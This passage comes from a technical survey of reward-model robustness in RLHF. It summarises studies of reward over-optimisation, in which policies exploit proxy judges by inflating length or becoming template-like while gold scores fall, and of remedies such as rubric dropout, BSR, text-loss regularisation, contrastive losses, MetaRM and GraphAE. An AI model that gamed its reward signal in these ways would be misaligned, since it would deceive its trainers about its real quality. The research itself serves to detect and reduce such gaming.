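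Two features of the test limit what we can conclude from it about data in practice. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. They also didn't train a policy. They tested only Best-of-N and a reweighting of responses that the starting model had already written, so they couldn't observe responses that only a trained policy would produce.

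### The same curve with a rubric

Over-optimisation can also occur with a scorer that wasn't trained by contrast. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, as the judge. For each prompt, the judge received a rubric of weighted criteria, such as "well-organized", and decided which ones the response met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

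Every 20 steps, the researchers had the policy answer questions from HealthBench-Hard, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The training judge graded the answers, and so did the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much. Both scores rose at first. Near step 240 the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent and then fell, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72 per cent. By step 600 the gap between the judges had widened from 29 points to 44. On science questions, the gold score fell more, from 67.5 per cent to about 46.

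If one judge scored answers higher than the other by a fixed amount, the two curves would stay parallel, so their divergence is better evidence of exploitation than the size of the gap. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the curves could also diverge if the gold judge scored more harshly as the policy's style changed, but the policy's late answers had also become uniform and template-like.

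Their remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step. They grade all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then no longer earns a reward at every step. With half the criteria dropped, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on the medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on the science questions.

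Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science questions, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The ordinary medical run scored higher at its peak than the average late result with dropout, so anyone able to check regularly with the gold judge would have done better to stop that run at step 240.

### Penalising drift in the scores

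Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, look for the cause of failure inside the reward model. The score w · h is the length of w times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. The Bradley-Terry loss always falls as the margin between the preferred and rejected scores grows, even when the pair is already in the right order. For example, it falls from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.018 at a margin of 4.

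In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the length of w stayed close to its initial value of 1, so the growing margins had to come from the hidden states. Over one pass through the data, the distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses increased steadily, and a few pairs moved very far apart. They argue that this spread makes scores unreliable on new inputs, much as classifiers become overconfident when their outputs grow too large.

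They add a penalty called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). For a batch of B pairs, the loss is

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · ( sum of all 2B scores / 2B )²

The penalty is λ times the square of the batch's average score. In a batch of two pairs, with scores of 3 and 1 in the first and 2 and −2 in the second, the average is 1, so the penalty is λ. Subtracting 1 from every score removes the penalty but leaves both margins unchanged, so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same.

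This penalty constrains the shift that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free. Because random batches mix different prompts, a model can keep every batch's average score near zero only if the midpoint between the two scores is near zero for most pairs. Margins can still be wide, since a pair with scores of 10 and −10 adds nothing to the average.

Hong and colleagues explain the penalty differently, as a restraint on extreme individual scores, with a gradient proportional to each response's own score. That is the gradient of a penalty on the average of the squared scores, like the one Fan and colleagues used in their web-text scorers. BSR penalises the square of the average, which pushes every score in the batch by the same amount. It is therefore somewhat unclear why BSR works, although Hong and colleagues measured a much narrower spread in the lengths of the hidden states when they used it.

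### Four kinds of test set

Hong and colleagues tested their reward models in a way that separates new prompts from new authors. Their data came from UltraFeedback, which has responses from 17 language models to each set of prompts. They trained on 51,200 examples, with another reward model, ArmoRM, providing the gold labels. Four further language models then answered the same prompts, which made it possible to build four test sets:

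| Test set | Prompts | Models that wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | seen in training | the original 17 |
| Prompt-disjoint | new | the original 17 |
| Response-disjoint | seen in training | four new ones |
| Mutual-disjoint | new | four new ones |

For the last three sets, the measure was Kendall's τ, the share of response pairs that two scorers order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. A τ of 0.5 means agreement on 75 per cent of pairs. The reward models' τ against the gold labels was roughly between 0.55 and 0.73 on new prompts, and roughly between 0.45 and 0.63 on familiar prompts with responses from new models. Unfamiliar models therefore seem to have reduced agreement more than unfamiliar prompts did, unless the four new models simply wrote responses that were closer in quality and harder to rank. Training changes a policy's responses, so the policy becomes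 an unfamiliar model even if its prompts stay the same.

BSR did better than the plain loss and three alternatives in all four settings. One alternative, a hinge loss, stops rewarding increases in the margin once it reaches a set size. Another divides the score difference by √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. The result cannot exceed √2, so inflating both scores gains nothing. The third pushes preferred scores up and rejected scores down, which the researchers expected to make the problem worse.

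Hong and colleagues also trained policies against the reward models with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. In the largest test, the reward models had 8 billion parameters and learned from 80,000 high-quality pairs. They report that BSR improved accuracy on difficult preference tasks by more than 5 per cent. The policy trained with it wrote responses that were 40 per cent shorter, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses with those of a reference model, was 7 per cent higher. Such a large fall in length suggests that the plain reward model had been rewarding wordiness. The shorter responses also won more often, so the extra words had added little of value.

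### Keeping the text-generation loss

A new reward head starts with random weights, and its early gradients can damage what the network learned from text before the head has learned anything useful. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to prevent this by keeping the language model's original output layer next to the reward head. Both use the same hidden states. The network learns to rank responses with one head and continues to predict text with the other:

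loss = (1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · text loss

The simplest text loss, and the most reliable in their tests, uses only the preferred response:

text loss = −log σ( β · log π(preferred response | prompt) )

Here π is the probability given by the retained output layer. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely, so the hidden states must remain good enough to generate that response. After training, the score comes only from the reward head.

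The derivation of this loss starts with the Bradley-Terry loss and adds an adversarial penalty for the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could get from the scorer. Substituting the known formula for the optimal policy turns this into a sum of the Bradley-Terry loss, a DPO loss and a text loss. The policy and the scorer determine each other exactly in the derivation, but in the method they are separate heads that only share hidden states. The derivation therefore suggests a form for the loss but doesn't guarantee that the scorer will stay reliable when a real policy is optimised against it.

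The table shows the preference accuracy, in per cent, of reward models built on Gemma 2B and trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of ranked pairs. The prompts and responses in HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and in MT-Bench differ from those in Unified-Feedback.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
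| Standard | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| With text loss | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Standard | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| With text loss | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

With 400,000 pairs, the text loss added 1.1 points on familiar data and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment. On MT-Bench it added 2.2, slightly less than an ensemble of three reward models did. Its advantage was clearer with less data. On RewardBench, cutting the training set to 40,000 pairs lowered a standard 7-billion-parameter reward model's score from 76.3 to 68.2. With the text loss and a linear head, the score fell only from 79.5 to 78.3.

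Freezing the network would also protect its hidden states, but it gave the worst results on all three test sets, scoring 63.8 per cent on Unified-Feedback when trained on 400,000 pairs. Li and colleagues had found the opposite with altered captions, where a head on a frozen network did much better than a fully trained network. This is probably because the network can learn a lot of use from real preferences, whereas edits made by a program mostly teach it to recognise that program's work.

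For the optimisation tests, Yang, Ding and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter gold model label 20,000 pairs and trained reward models on them. In Best-of-N with N up to 405, selecting with the standard 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the average gold score by only about 0.5, and the score dropped at the largest values of N. The new model, trained with the text loss, raised it by about 1.5. Under PPO, the gold scores of policies trained with the standard reward models began to fall early in training, while those of policies trained with the new models kept rising. When the researchers reversed 25 per cent of the labels, the new models still reached a gold score above 1.0 without a significant decline.

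These runs made one pass over 20,000 prompts, so they show that over-optimisation was delayed for at least that long. The gold model and the larger reward models it was used to check were all versions of Mistral 7B. Models with the same origin may share mistakes, and a policy that exploits a shared mistake raises its scores from both the reward model and the gold model. Gao and colleagues had warned of this weakness in their own set-up.

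### Separate reward models and the reward implied by DPO

In theory, the score implied by DPO, β · log(π/π₀), can represent the same rankings as a separate reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two in practice in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of scorer on each of three preference datasets, using three language models of 2 or 7 billion parameters and three random seeds. They then tested each scorer on the same dataset and on five others.

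On held-out data from the training set, neither the separate reward model nor DPO's implied reward was better overall. The separate model was more accurate in 52 per cent of the experiments there, and in more than 90 per cent on the other datasets. Under distribution shift, DPO's implied reward was 3 per cent less accurate on average and 7 per cent less accurate at worst.

Fitting the training data well did not prevent the implied reward from doing worse on unfamiliar data. With Gemma 7B trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human-ranked conversations, it scored higher on similar conversations, at 75.3 per cent against 71.7, but lower on the other datasets, at 66.3 against 68.3. However, with Gemma 2B, the implied reward won in four of 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, mostly by about a point. It lost by about 5 points when trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar or Chatbot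 Arena, two other collections of chat responses.

Because datasets differ in many ways, Lin and colleagues also changed prompts and responses separately. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles judged by the same labellers. They changed the responses by keeping the UltraFeedback prompts and having versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 ranked. The implied reward was less accurate in both tests.

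The implied reward's weakness also affected the policy trained with it. A Gemma 2B policy already trained with DPO generated eight responses per prompt, a scorer picked the best and worst, and the policy was trained on these pairs with DPO again. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 started at 10.1 per cent. After two rounds, it reached 13.9 per cent with a separate reward model as the scorer but only 11.1 per cent with the implied reward, so most of the improvement depended on the separate model.

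These results are compatible with the benefit of a text loss, because the two methods use text probabilities differently. The text loss helps preserve the hidden states, but a reward head still computes the score. DPO's implied reward consists entirely of text probabilities, so DPO has to express a preference by changing the probabilities of particular words. Lin and colleagues suggest that its reward is therefore limited by how well the model can generate text. When Yang, Ding and colleagues replaced their text loss with a DPO loss, using 40,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment fell from 78.7 to 71.6 per cent.

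### Nemotron-Cascade: limiting the prompts

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA handled an imperfect reward model in a full training programme. NVIDIA built the policies on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. After supervised training, it applied reinforcement learning one subject at a time, starting with RLHF using a learned reward model, then moving to instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering.

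During RLHF, prompts unlike the reward model's training data made training unstable. A reward model with 72 billion parameters was more robust than smaller ones. The researchers restricted RLHF to the kinds of prompts found in the reward model's training data.

The benefit of size agrees with the 2022 curves, in which larger reward models could take more optimisation before the gold score fell. It also extends that finding well beyond the experiment's largest trained reward model, which had 3 billion parameters. NVIDIA's reward model was five to nine times as large as the policies it trained. This adds less computation than the ratio suggests, because the reward model reads each finished response once, while the policy has to generate it token by token.

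Restricting the prompts removes one source of unfamiliar inputs, but the policy's responses still change during training. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, responses from new authors seemed to be harder for reward models than new prompts were. With the restriction, RLHF also never directly trains the policy on the excluded kinds of prompt, so the policy has to generalise to them from its other training. That may be safer than training it on a score that means little.

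Wang and colleagues report that RLHF made responses less wordy and improved reasoning far beyond what they expected from training on preferences, and that the later stages rarely undid these gains. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the full training programme raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 17.9 points to 87.9, and the 14-billion-parameter model's by 12.6 points to 89.5. Those increases also reflect the later stages, so they can't be credited to the reward model alone.

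## Adding a contrastive loss to a preference reward model

The Bradley-Terry loss compares only a reward model's final scores, so it can be satisfied by any arrangement of hidden states that gives the preferred response a higher score. Several research groups have added a second loss that compares the hidden states themselves, pulling some together and pushing others apart. They hope this will make the reward model more reliable on unfamiliar prompts and responses. Yang, Ding and colleagues hoped for the same from their text-generation loss, which is not contrastive.

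An early argument for adding a contrastive loss came from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, a report from Fudan University by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024). They plotted a reward model's hidden states in two dimensions and found that those for preferred and rejected responses overlapped heavily. They concluded that the model was missing subtle differences. Adding the loss reduced the overlap.

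But overlap isn't necessarily a fault. Hidden states also encode what a response is about, and the reward model only has to order two responses to the same prompt. If the prompts are spread widely and each preferred response lies slightly to the same side of the rejected one, the two groups overlap almost completely, yet the model can still rank every pair correctly. Accuracy on new pairs is therefore better evidence than the plot.

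### SimCSE and SwAV

The Fudan group tried two losses that other researchers had developed, SimCSE for sentences and SwAV for images. Both use dropout, which sets a small random share of a network's internal values to zero. Processing the same response twice with different dropout gives two slightly different hidden states.

SimCSE treats these two hidden states as a matching pair and those of the other responses in the batch as negatives. It then applies the InfoNCE loss to their cosine similarities. This loss doesn't use preference labels, so an excellent answer to a different prompt is a negative, as is the rejected answer to the same prompt.

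SwAV learns a set of reference vectors called prototypes, 20 or 50 of them in these experiments. It computes how strongly each hidden state belongs to each prototype and trains the network to predict one copy's memberships from the other copy. If the second copy belongs 80 per cent to one prototype, the network should predict a probability near 0.8 for that prototype from the first copy. SwAV doesn't compare responses with each other, so it has no negatives in the usual sense.

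The reward model is trained to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss plus a weighted contrastive loss. The group also tried "diff" versions, which apply the contrastive loss to the preferred response's hidden state minus the rejected one's. SimCSE-diff pushes the difference vectors of different pairs apart. A linear head can rank all the pairs correctly only if these vectors point partly in one shared direction, so SimCSE-diff partly conflicts with the Bradley-Terry loss.

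In *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured the preference accuracy of these reward models, all built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The first two datasets in the table are familiar to the models, while WebGPT and SHP are collections of ranked answers they hadn't trained on.

| Loss added | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries | WebGPT | SHP |
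|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 73.2 | 60.2 | 52.1 |
| SwAV | 74.1 | 73.8 | 62.8 | 53.1 |
| SwAV-diff | 73.6 | 73.1 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| SimCSE | 74.6 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 53.7 |
| SimCSE-diff | 73.8 | 73.4 | 62.1 | 54.3 |

The gains are larger on unfamiliar data, where they range from 0.1 to 2.6 points, but every reward model is close to guessing on SHP. The paper gives no margins of error, and its tests of different settings suggest that gains of this size depend on the settings chosen. With SwAV, changing the number of prototypes from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy on HH-RLHF from 74.1 to 72.3 per cent, below the plain reward model. Raising the dropout rate from 5 to 30 per cent lowered accuracy to 59.9 per cent.

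The group then trained policies with PPO, without a KL penalty, and compared their responses on 100 prompts per task, mostly using GPT-4 as the judge. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the SimCSE policy beat the ordinary PPO policy 66 times and lost 7 times, while the SwAV policy won 9, lost 5 and tied 86. On summaries, the SimCSE-diff policy won 46 and lost 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

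All four policies also did better than ordinary PPO on Arena-Hard, winning 54 to 57 per cent of comparisons. Their responses were 7 to 17 per cent longer, however, and the score wasn't adjusted for length.

### Keeping scores apart as the policy changes

The Fudan group's other method, *MetaRM* (2024), adapts the reward model to the policy's new responses without labelling them. Dou, Liu and colleagues sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts at different stages of policy training and compared their scores. The score differences became less varied as training went on. The researchers took this as a sign that the reward model could no longer tell the responses apart, but the responses may also have become more alike.

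MetaRM starts with a measure of how far apart the scores are. For k responses to one prompt, with scores s₁ to s_k, it is

J = (2/k²) · sum over all pairs of σ(|sᵢ − sⱼ|)

A pair with equal scores contributes σ(0) = 0.5 to the sum, and a pair whose scores differ by 2 contributes 0.88. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute J on a batch of responses from the current policy.
2. Make a trial change to the reward model's parameters that increases J.
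3. With the changed parameters, compute the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss on a batch of the original labelled pairs.
4. Go back to the parameters from before the trial change and update them with that gradient.

The loss in part 3 is approximately L + η · (∇L · ∇J), where L is the Bradley-Terry loss and η is the size of the trial step. The second term is negative when increasing J also reduces L. Training therefore favours parameters at which spreading out the new scores also improves the ranking of the labelled pairs.

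J depends only on the size of each gap, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same value as scores of 1 and 3. The reward model therefore has to learn which response is better from the old pairs, and what it learns may not apply to the new responses. The researchers found that MetaRM spread out the scores of new responses and left accuracy on the original validation data about the same, but they didn't measure whether it ranked the new responses correctly.

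In each round, they adapted the reward model to the latest policy and ran PPO again. The table shows how many times out of 100 GPT-4 preferred the new policy's response to the starting model's. Most of the remaining dialogue comparisons were ties.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 44 | 65 | 69 | 64 | – |
| Helpfulness | 39 | 62 | 73 | 67 | – |
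| Summaries | 51 | 55 | 67 | 78 | 72 |

Performance on all three tasks fell in the last round, and human judges found the same. In the fourth round on dialogue, the reward kept rising, which suggests over-optimisation. Each fall is only 5 or 6 points on 100 prompts, so none is convincing alone.

The best MetaRM policies also beat ordinary PPO, by 65 wins to 5 on helpfulness and 62 to 31 on summaries. But these policies had gone through three or four rounds of training, and the researchers picked the best round using the same kind of comparison. They don't report a control that ran PPO for as many rounds with an ordinary reward model, so some of the advantage may come from the extra training.

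For the out-of-distribution test, the group kept the labelled pairs from HH-RLHF but adapted the reward model using responses to prompts from two other datasets, Oasst1 and PKU-SafeRLHF. They report that the resulting policies still beat both the starting model and ordinary PPO, though by slightly less than on familiar prompts. MetaRM had an advantage in this test because it could sample responses to the new kind of prompt in advance.

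### Two points in a correct solution

SimCSE and MetaRM both compare whole responses, while Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) compare points within responses in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*. The researchers, at Scale AI, wanted the hidden state in the middle of a response to indicate how good the finished response would be.

Their main experiments used solutions that Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, had written for the training problems of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. They paired correct with incorrect solutions to the same problem, which gave 257,584 pairs covering 12,518 problems. The reward model started from a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama that solves problems by writing Python code.

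For each pair, training adds these steps to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

1. Pick two random points in the correct solution, one later than the other. Their hidden states form the positive pair.
2. Pick another random point in the correct solution and any point in the incorrect one. These form the negative pair.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair, c⁺ for the positive and c⁻ for the negative.
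4. Compute the contrastive loss, −log σ(c⁺) − log(1 − σ(c⁻)).
5. Multiply it by 0.5 and add it to the Bradley-Terry loss.

With c⁺ = 0.6 and c⁻ = 0.2, the contrastive loss is 0.44 + 0.80 = 1.24. The lowest possible value is 0.63, when c⁺ is 1 and c⁻ is −1.

Unlike the InfoNCE and Bradley-Terry losses, this loss also gives the similarity a meaningful zero. Adding 0.1 to both similarities lowers the first term but raises the second, so such a shift can change the loss. If the network could give any similarity to any pair, zero would mean that the pair was equally likely to be positive or negative.

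The random choice of points introduces some noise. A language model's hidden state at a token depends only on the text up to that token. If a correct and an incorrect solution begin with the same lines, their hidden states there are identical, so the loss cannot push them apart.

### Scoring an unfinished solution

After training, Nath and colleagues average the hidden states at the last token of every correct training solution and call the result the goal state. They then score a partial solution by the cosine similarity between the hidden state at its last token and the goal state. They call this score a Q-value, the reinforcement learning term for the future reward expected from taking an action in a given situation. Here the action is adding the next token.

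The goal state is the same for every problem, so a high Q-value means that the hidden state resembles those at the end of correct solutions in general, not that the solution is approaching that problem's particular answer. The reward head also computes its score from the hidden state, and in partly finished solutions the two scores correlate at about 0.98. Replacing the linear head with a small network reduced this to between 0.87 and 0.92. The Q-value therefore adds little information to the reward score, but its zero is more meaningful.

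The researchers used zero as a threshold, sampling 50 solutions per problem and discarding any whose Q-value fell below it at any token. Taking the most common answer among the rest raised accuracy from 84.8 to 86.0 per cent on GSM8K and from 55.6 to 59.6 per cent on MATH. The filter discarded 66 per cent of the MATH solutions, including some correct ones. Stopping each discarded solution at its first negative value would have avoided generating 56 per cent of the tokens.

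In some examples, the Q-value drops exactly where the reasoning goes wrong, such as when a program multiplies a price per dozen by the number of doughnuts in a dozen. In others, it is too noisy to locate the mistake.

Nath and colleagues warn that an unfinished response can score highly if it looks likely to end well. In creative writing, for example, a policy might earn a high reward for a story without an ending.

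### Separating correct from incorrect solutions

The study's main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares the standard reward model with two contrastive ones. One takes its negatives from the incorrect solution to the same problem, as described above, and the other takes them from arbitrary solutions.

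| Test set | Standard | Same-problem negatives | Arbitrary negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (familiar) | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| MATH (familiar) | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.626 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.832 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| ASDiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| MAWPS | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.760 |
| SVAMP | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.802 |

With same-problem negatives, AUROC rose by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the familiar test sets and by 0.04 on average on the other five. With arbitrary negatives, it fell below the standard reward model's on four of those five. This fits the argument about caption scorers that training with borrowed negatives teaches a scorer to match topics.

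All five unfamiliar sets contain mathematics problems. GSM-Hard, for example, is GSM8K with larger numbers. The results show that the reward model can handle new problems of a similar kind, but provide little evidence about other subjects. Nath and colleagues also chose how to sample the points after comparing alternatives on these same sets. One alternative lowered AUROC on MAWPS from 0.819 to 0.729, so this choice mattered as much as adding the loss.

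The test used one solution per problem, so AUROC compared solutions to different problems. A scorer could do well by giving low scores to all solutions of hard problems, without finding any errors. The Bradley-Terry loss also doesn't make scores comparable between prompts, which puts the standard reward model at a disadvantage.

Another experiment avoids both problems by having each reward model choose among 50 solutions to the same problem. The standard model's choice was correct 80.8 per cent of the time on GSM8K and 43.8 per cent on MATH, compared with 84.6 and 51.7 per cent for the contrastive model's. The contrastive loss therefore improved ranking within a problem, at least on familiar data. On MATH, however, taking the most common of the 50 answers was more accurate than either model, at 55.6 per cent.

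### Training policies on the contrastive score

Nath and colleagues then trained policies with PPO on each reward model and compared these policies with one trained with DPO. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four runs for the trained policies.

| Test set | Before training | PPO, standard | PPO, contrastive | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (familiar) | 75.9 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
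| MATH (familiar) | 43.6 | 43.4 | 45.1 | 44.8 |
| algebra222 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 70.9 | 64.8 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1 | 61.1 | 62.7 | 59.9 |
| ASDiv | 77.7 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 76.9 |
| MAWPS | 93.5 | 91.6 | 93.6 | 90.3 |
| SVAMP | 79.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 | 76.6 |

DPO nearly matched the contrastive reward model on the familiar sets, but on all five others it left the policy slightly worse than before training. Lin and colleagues had found a similar weakness in DPO's implied reward on unfamiliar data. The standard reward model also made the policy worse on three of the five. Only the contrastive reward model did not make the policy worse on any set, though its gain on MAWPS was just 0.1 points.

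The differences on SVAMP and algebra222 exceed the variation between runs. The 95 per cent confidence intervals on algebra222 are 65.8 ± 1.6 for the standard reward model and 70.9 ± 1.7 for the contrastive one. But the set has only 222 problems, so the difference is about 11 solved problems.

During PPO, the reward models scored unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses. About three quarters of the prompts came from MathQA, a dataset that wasn't in their training data. The responses came from the policy, whereas Mixtral had generated the training pairs. Nath and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may explain why the policies improved less than the AUROC did, and recommend retraining the reward model on the policy's own solutions. The mismatch was probably mild, because the CodeLlama policy had been fine-tuned on Mixtral's solutions.

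The researchers also ran PPO for five times as long to see whether the policy would exploit the reward. Accuracy didn't collapse with either reward model. The contrastive model's lead on SVAMP shrank from 3.1 points to 0.5, but its average lead on the five unfamiliar sets stayed at about 1.5. The test is useful because it measures accuracy against the true answers, but it is fairly mild because the policy's learning rate was low and a KL penalty applied.

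On HH-RLHF, the contrastive loss raised the accuracy of reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 68.2 to 70.5 per cent. The Fudan group's plain reward model had reached 73.7 per cent on the group's own held-out part of the same dataset, with an older and slightly smaller language model. Nath and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high for this experiment, so their baseline may have been poorly tuned.

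They also used the goal state to steer Llama 3 directly. They averaged the hidden states of 20 highly rated answers and, during generation, favoured continuations similar to that average. GPT-4 chose these responses over those of a fine-tuned model 54.8 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 60.8 per cent for complexity. The judgements of quality deserve some caution, because the paper describes one steered answer as correct even though it places the pound in the metric system.

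### Refining a finished reward model

A contrastive loss can also improve a reward model after it has been trained. In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, Lochab and Zhang (2025) freeze the reward model and add a network about 3 per cent of its size. The network takes a response's hidden state and a possible score, and rates how plausible the score is for that response.

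The loss contrasts different scores for the same response. For each training response, the positive is the frozen model's own score with a little random noise added, and the 768 negatives are drawn from a wide normal distribution around it. The loss is InfoNCE, corrected for how likely that distribution is to produce each score. With this correction, the network learns how plausible a score is, rather than how plausible it is relative to its probability under that distribution.

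To score a new response, the method searches for the most plausible score in up to 50 small steps. It starts from the frozen model's score if that lies between −2 and 2, and otherwise from a random number in that range. On the training data, the main reward model's scores have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 2.31. If they are roughly normal, about 40 per cent of responses get a random start. These responses could receive different scores on different runs, unless the search always reaches the same peak.

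The network's training targets are the frozen model's own scores, so it learns from no new judgements of quality. Lochab and Zhang first discard the quarter of pairs that the frozen model ranks differently from the labels. Some of those labels are probably wrong. When the Fudan group had ten reward models vote on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 agreed with the label on only 16 per cent of the 500 validation pairs where the vote went most strongly against it. But the frozen model will have misranked other discarded pairs, and removing them loses the evidence of its mistakes.

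Lochab and Zhang give one example in which the method fixes a serious error. The prompt asks for a speech arguing that one gender is superior. The frozen model scored a refusal at 7.10 and a speech that complied at 10.59. After refinement, the refusal scored 6.46 and the speech 0.49.

On RewardBench, with a tiny reward model of 44 million parameters, the results were mixed:

| Category | Frozen model | Refined |
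|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.0% | 78.2% |
| Hard chat | 31.0% | 35.5% |
| Safety | 40.9% | 42.4% |
| Reasoning | 67.5% | 68.5% |

Each question is a choice between two responses, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The frozen model does worse than guessing on hard chat and safety, and adding random noise to its scores would move both results up towards 50. Noise would also lower the chat result, which did fall. But noise can't explain the small gain on reasoning, or the rise from 52.1 to 58.1 per cent on harmlessness questions in another benchmark, RMB. The method therefore seems to help, but part of the gain may come from making a bad ranking more random.

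Adding the contrastive loss to an already accurate 8-billion-parameter reward model raised its average only from 93.1 to 93.4 per cent on RewardBench and from 66.7 to 66.9 per cent on RMB. The researchers used different settings for the two benchmarks.

The policy training results are more encouraging. Lochab and Zhang trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 PPO steps and tracked its score from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Policies trained on the refined scores reached higher gold scores than those trained on the frozen model or on ensembles of three reward models, and their gold scores began to decline later. Every method eventually led to over-optimisation. A strong KL penalty narrowed the differences between methods.

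The refinement may help because it rechecks unusually high scores, where errors do the most harm. It roughly doubled the time to score responses, while the ensembles tripled it.

### Sharing scores between similar responses

The hidden states of an ordinary preference reward model can also be useful during policy training, without a contrastive loss. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) uses them to adjust the scores in algorithms such as GRPO, which compare several responses to the same prompt. The reward model stays fixed, unlike in methods that train a contrastive head alongside the policy.

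Their method, GraphAE, assumes that responses with similar hidden states should have similar scores. For each pair of responses, it computes a weight Kᵢⱼ that is close to 1 if their hidden states are close together and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It then replaces the original scores r with new scores x that minimise

sum of (xᵢ − rᵢ)² + λ · sum over pairs of Kᵢⱼ · (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

The first part keeps the new scores near the old ones, and the second pulls the scores of similar responses together. Suppose two fairly similar responses, with K = 0.5, have scores of 4 and 1, and a third response unlike either has a score of 2. With λ = 1, the first two scores become 3.25 and 1.75, while the third stays at 2. GRPO then uses the new scores as usual.

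Li, Fu and Guo trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with groups of eight responses per prompt. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 57.8 per cent with GraphAE, compared with 51.5 per cent with ordinary GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GraphAE raised the win rate from 35.9 to 44.2 per cent, or from 36.3 to 42.9 per cent after adjusting for length. The adjusted gain is smaller, so longer responses probably account for some of the improvement. The average MT-Bench score barely changed.

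The control experiments show that the hidden states matter. Neither pulling all eight scores towards their average nor weighting pairs by the difference between their scores had much effect. Using the policy's own hidden states gave a moderate gain. Assigning the reward model's hidden states to the wrong responses made the policy worse than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

The benefit also depended on the reward model. The correlation between the distance separating hidden states and the difference in scores was 0.87 for the main reward model and 0.71 for an older one, Eurus-RM-7B. The gain on Arena-Hard was 6.3 points with the main model and 2.9 with Eurus-RM-7B. The researchers tested only three reward models, so this pattern is suggestive at most.

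GraphAE can correct an isolated error, because a response that the reward model overrates by accident will usually have neighbours with more reasonable scores. It helps much less when many responses share a quirk that the reward model overrates. Their hidden states are likely to be close together and their scores are all likely to be inflated, so averaging the scores leaves the error in place. Policy training tends to produce more and more such responses, and the study didn't test GraphAE against a gold score as they became more common.

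## POLAR: learning to tell one language model's answers from another's

Scorers in the story and caption studies sometimes learned to recognise who wrote a text instead of judging how good it was. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) make recognising authorship the training goal in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. Their method, POLAR (policy discriminative learning), gives the scorer a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer. The scorer learns to score the candidate higher when the same language model wrote both answers. Only a short second stage of training uses human rankings. During reinforcement learning, every prompt comes with a reference answer, and the policy's reward is the score its answer gets against that reference.

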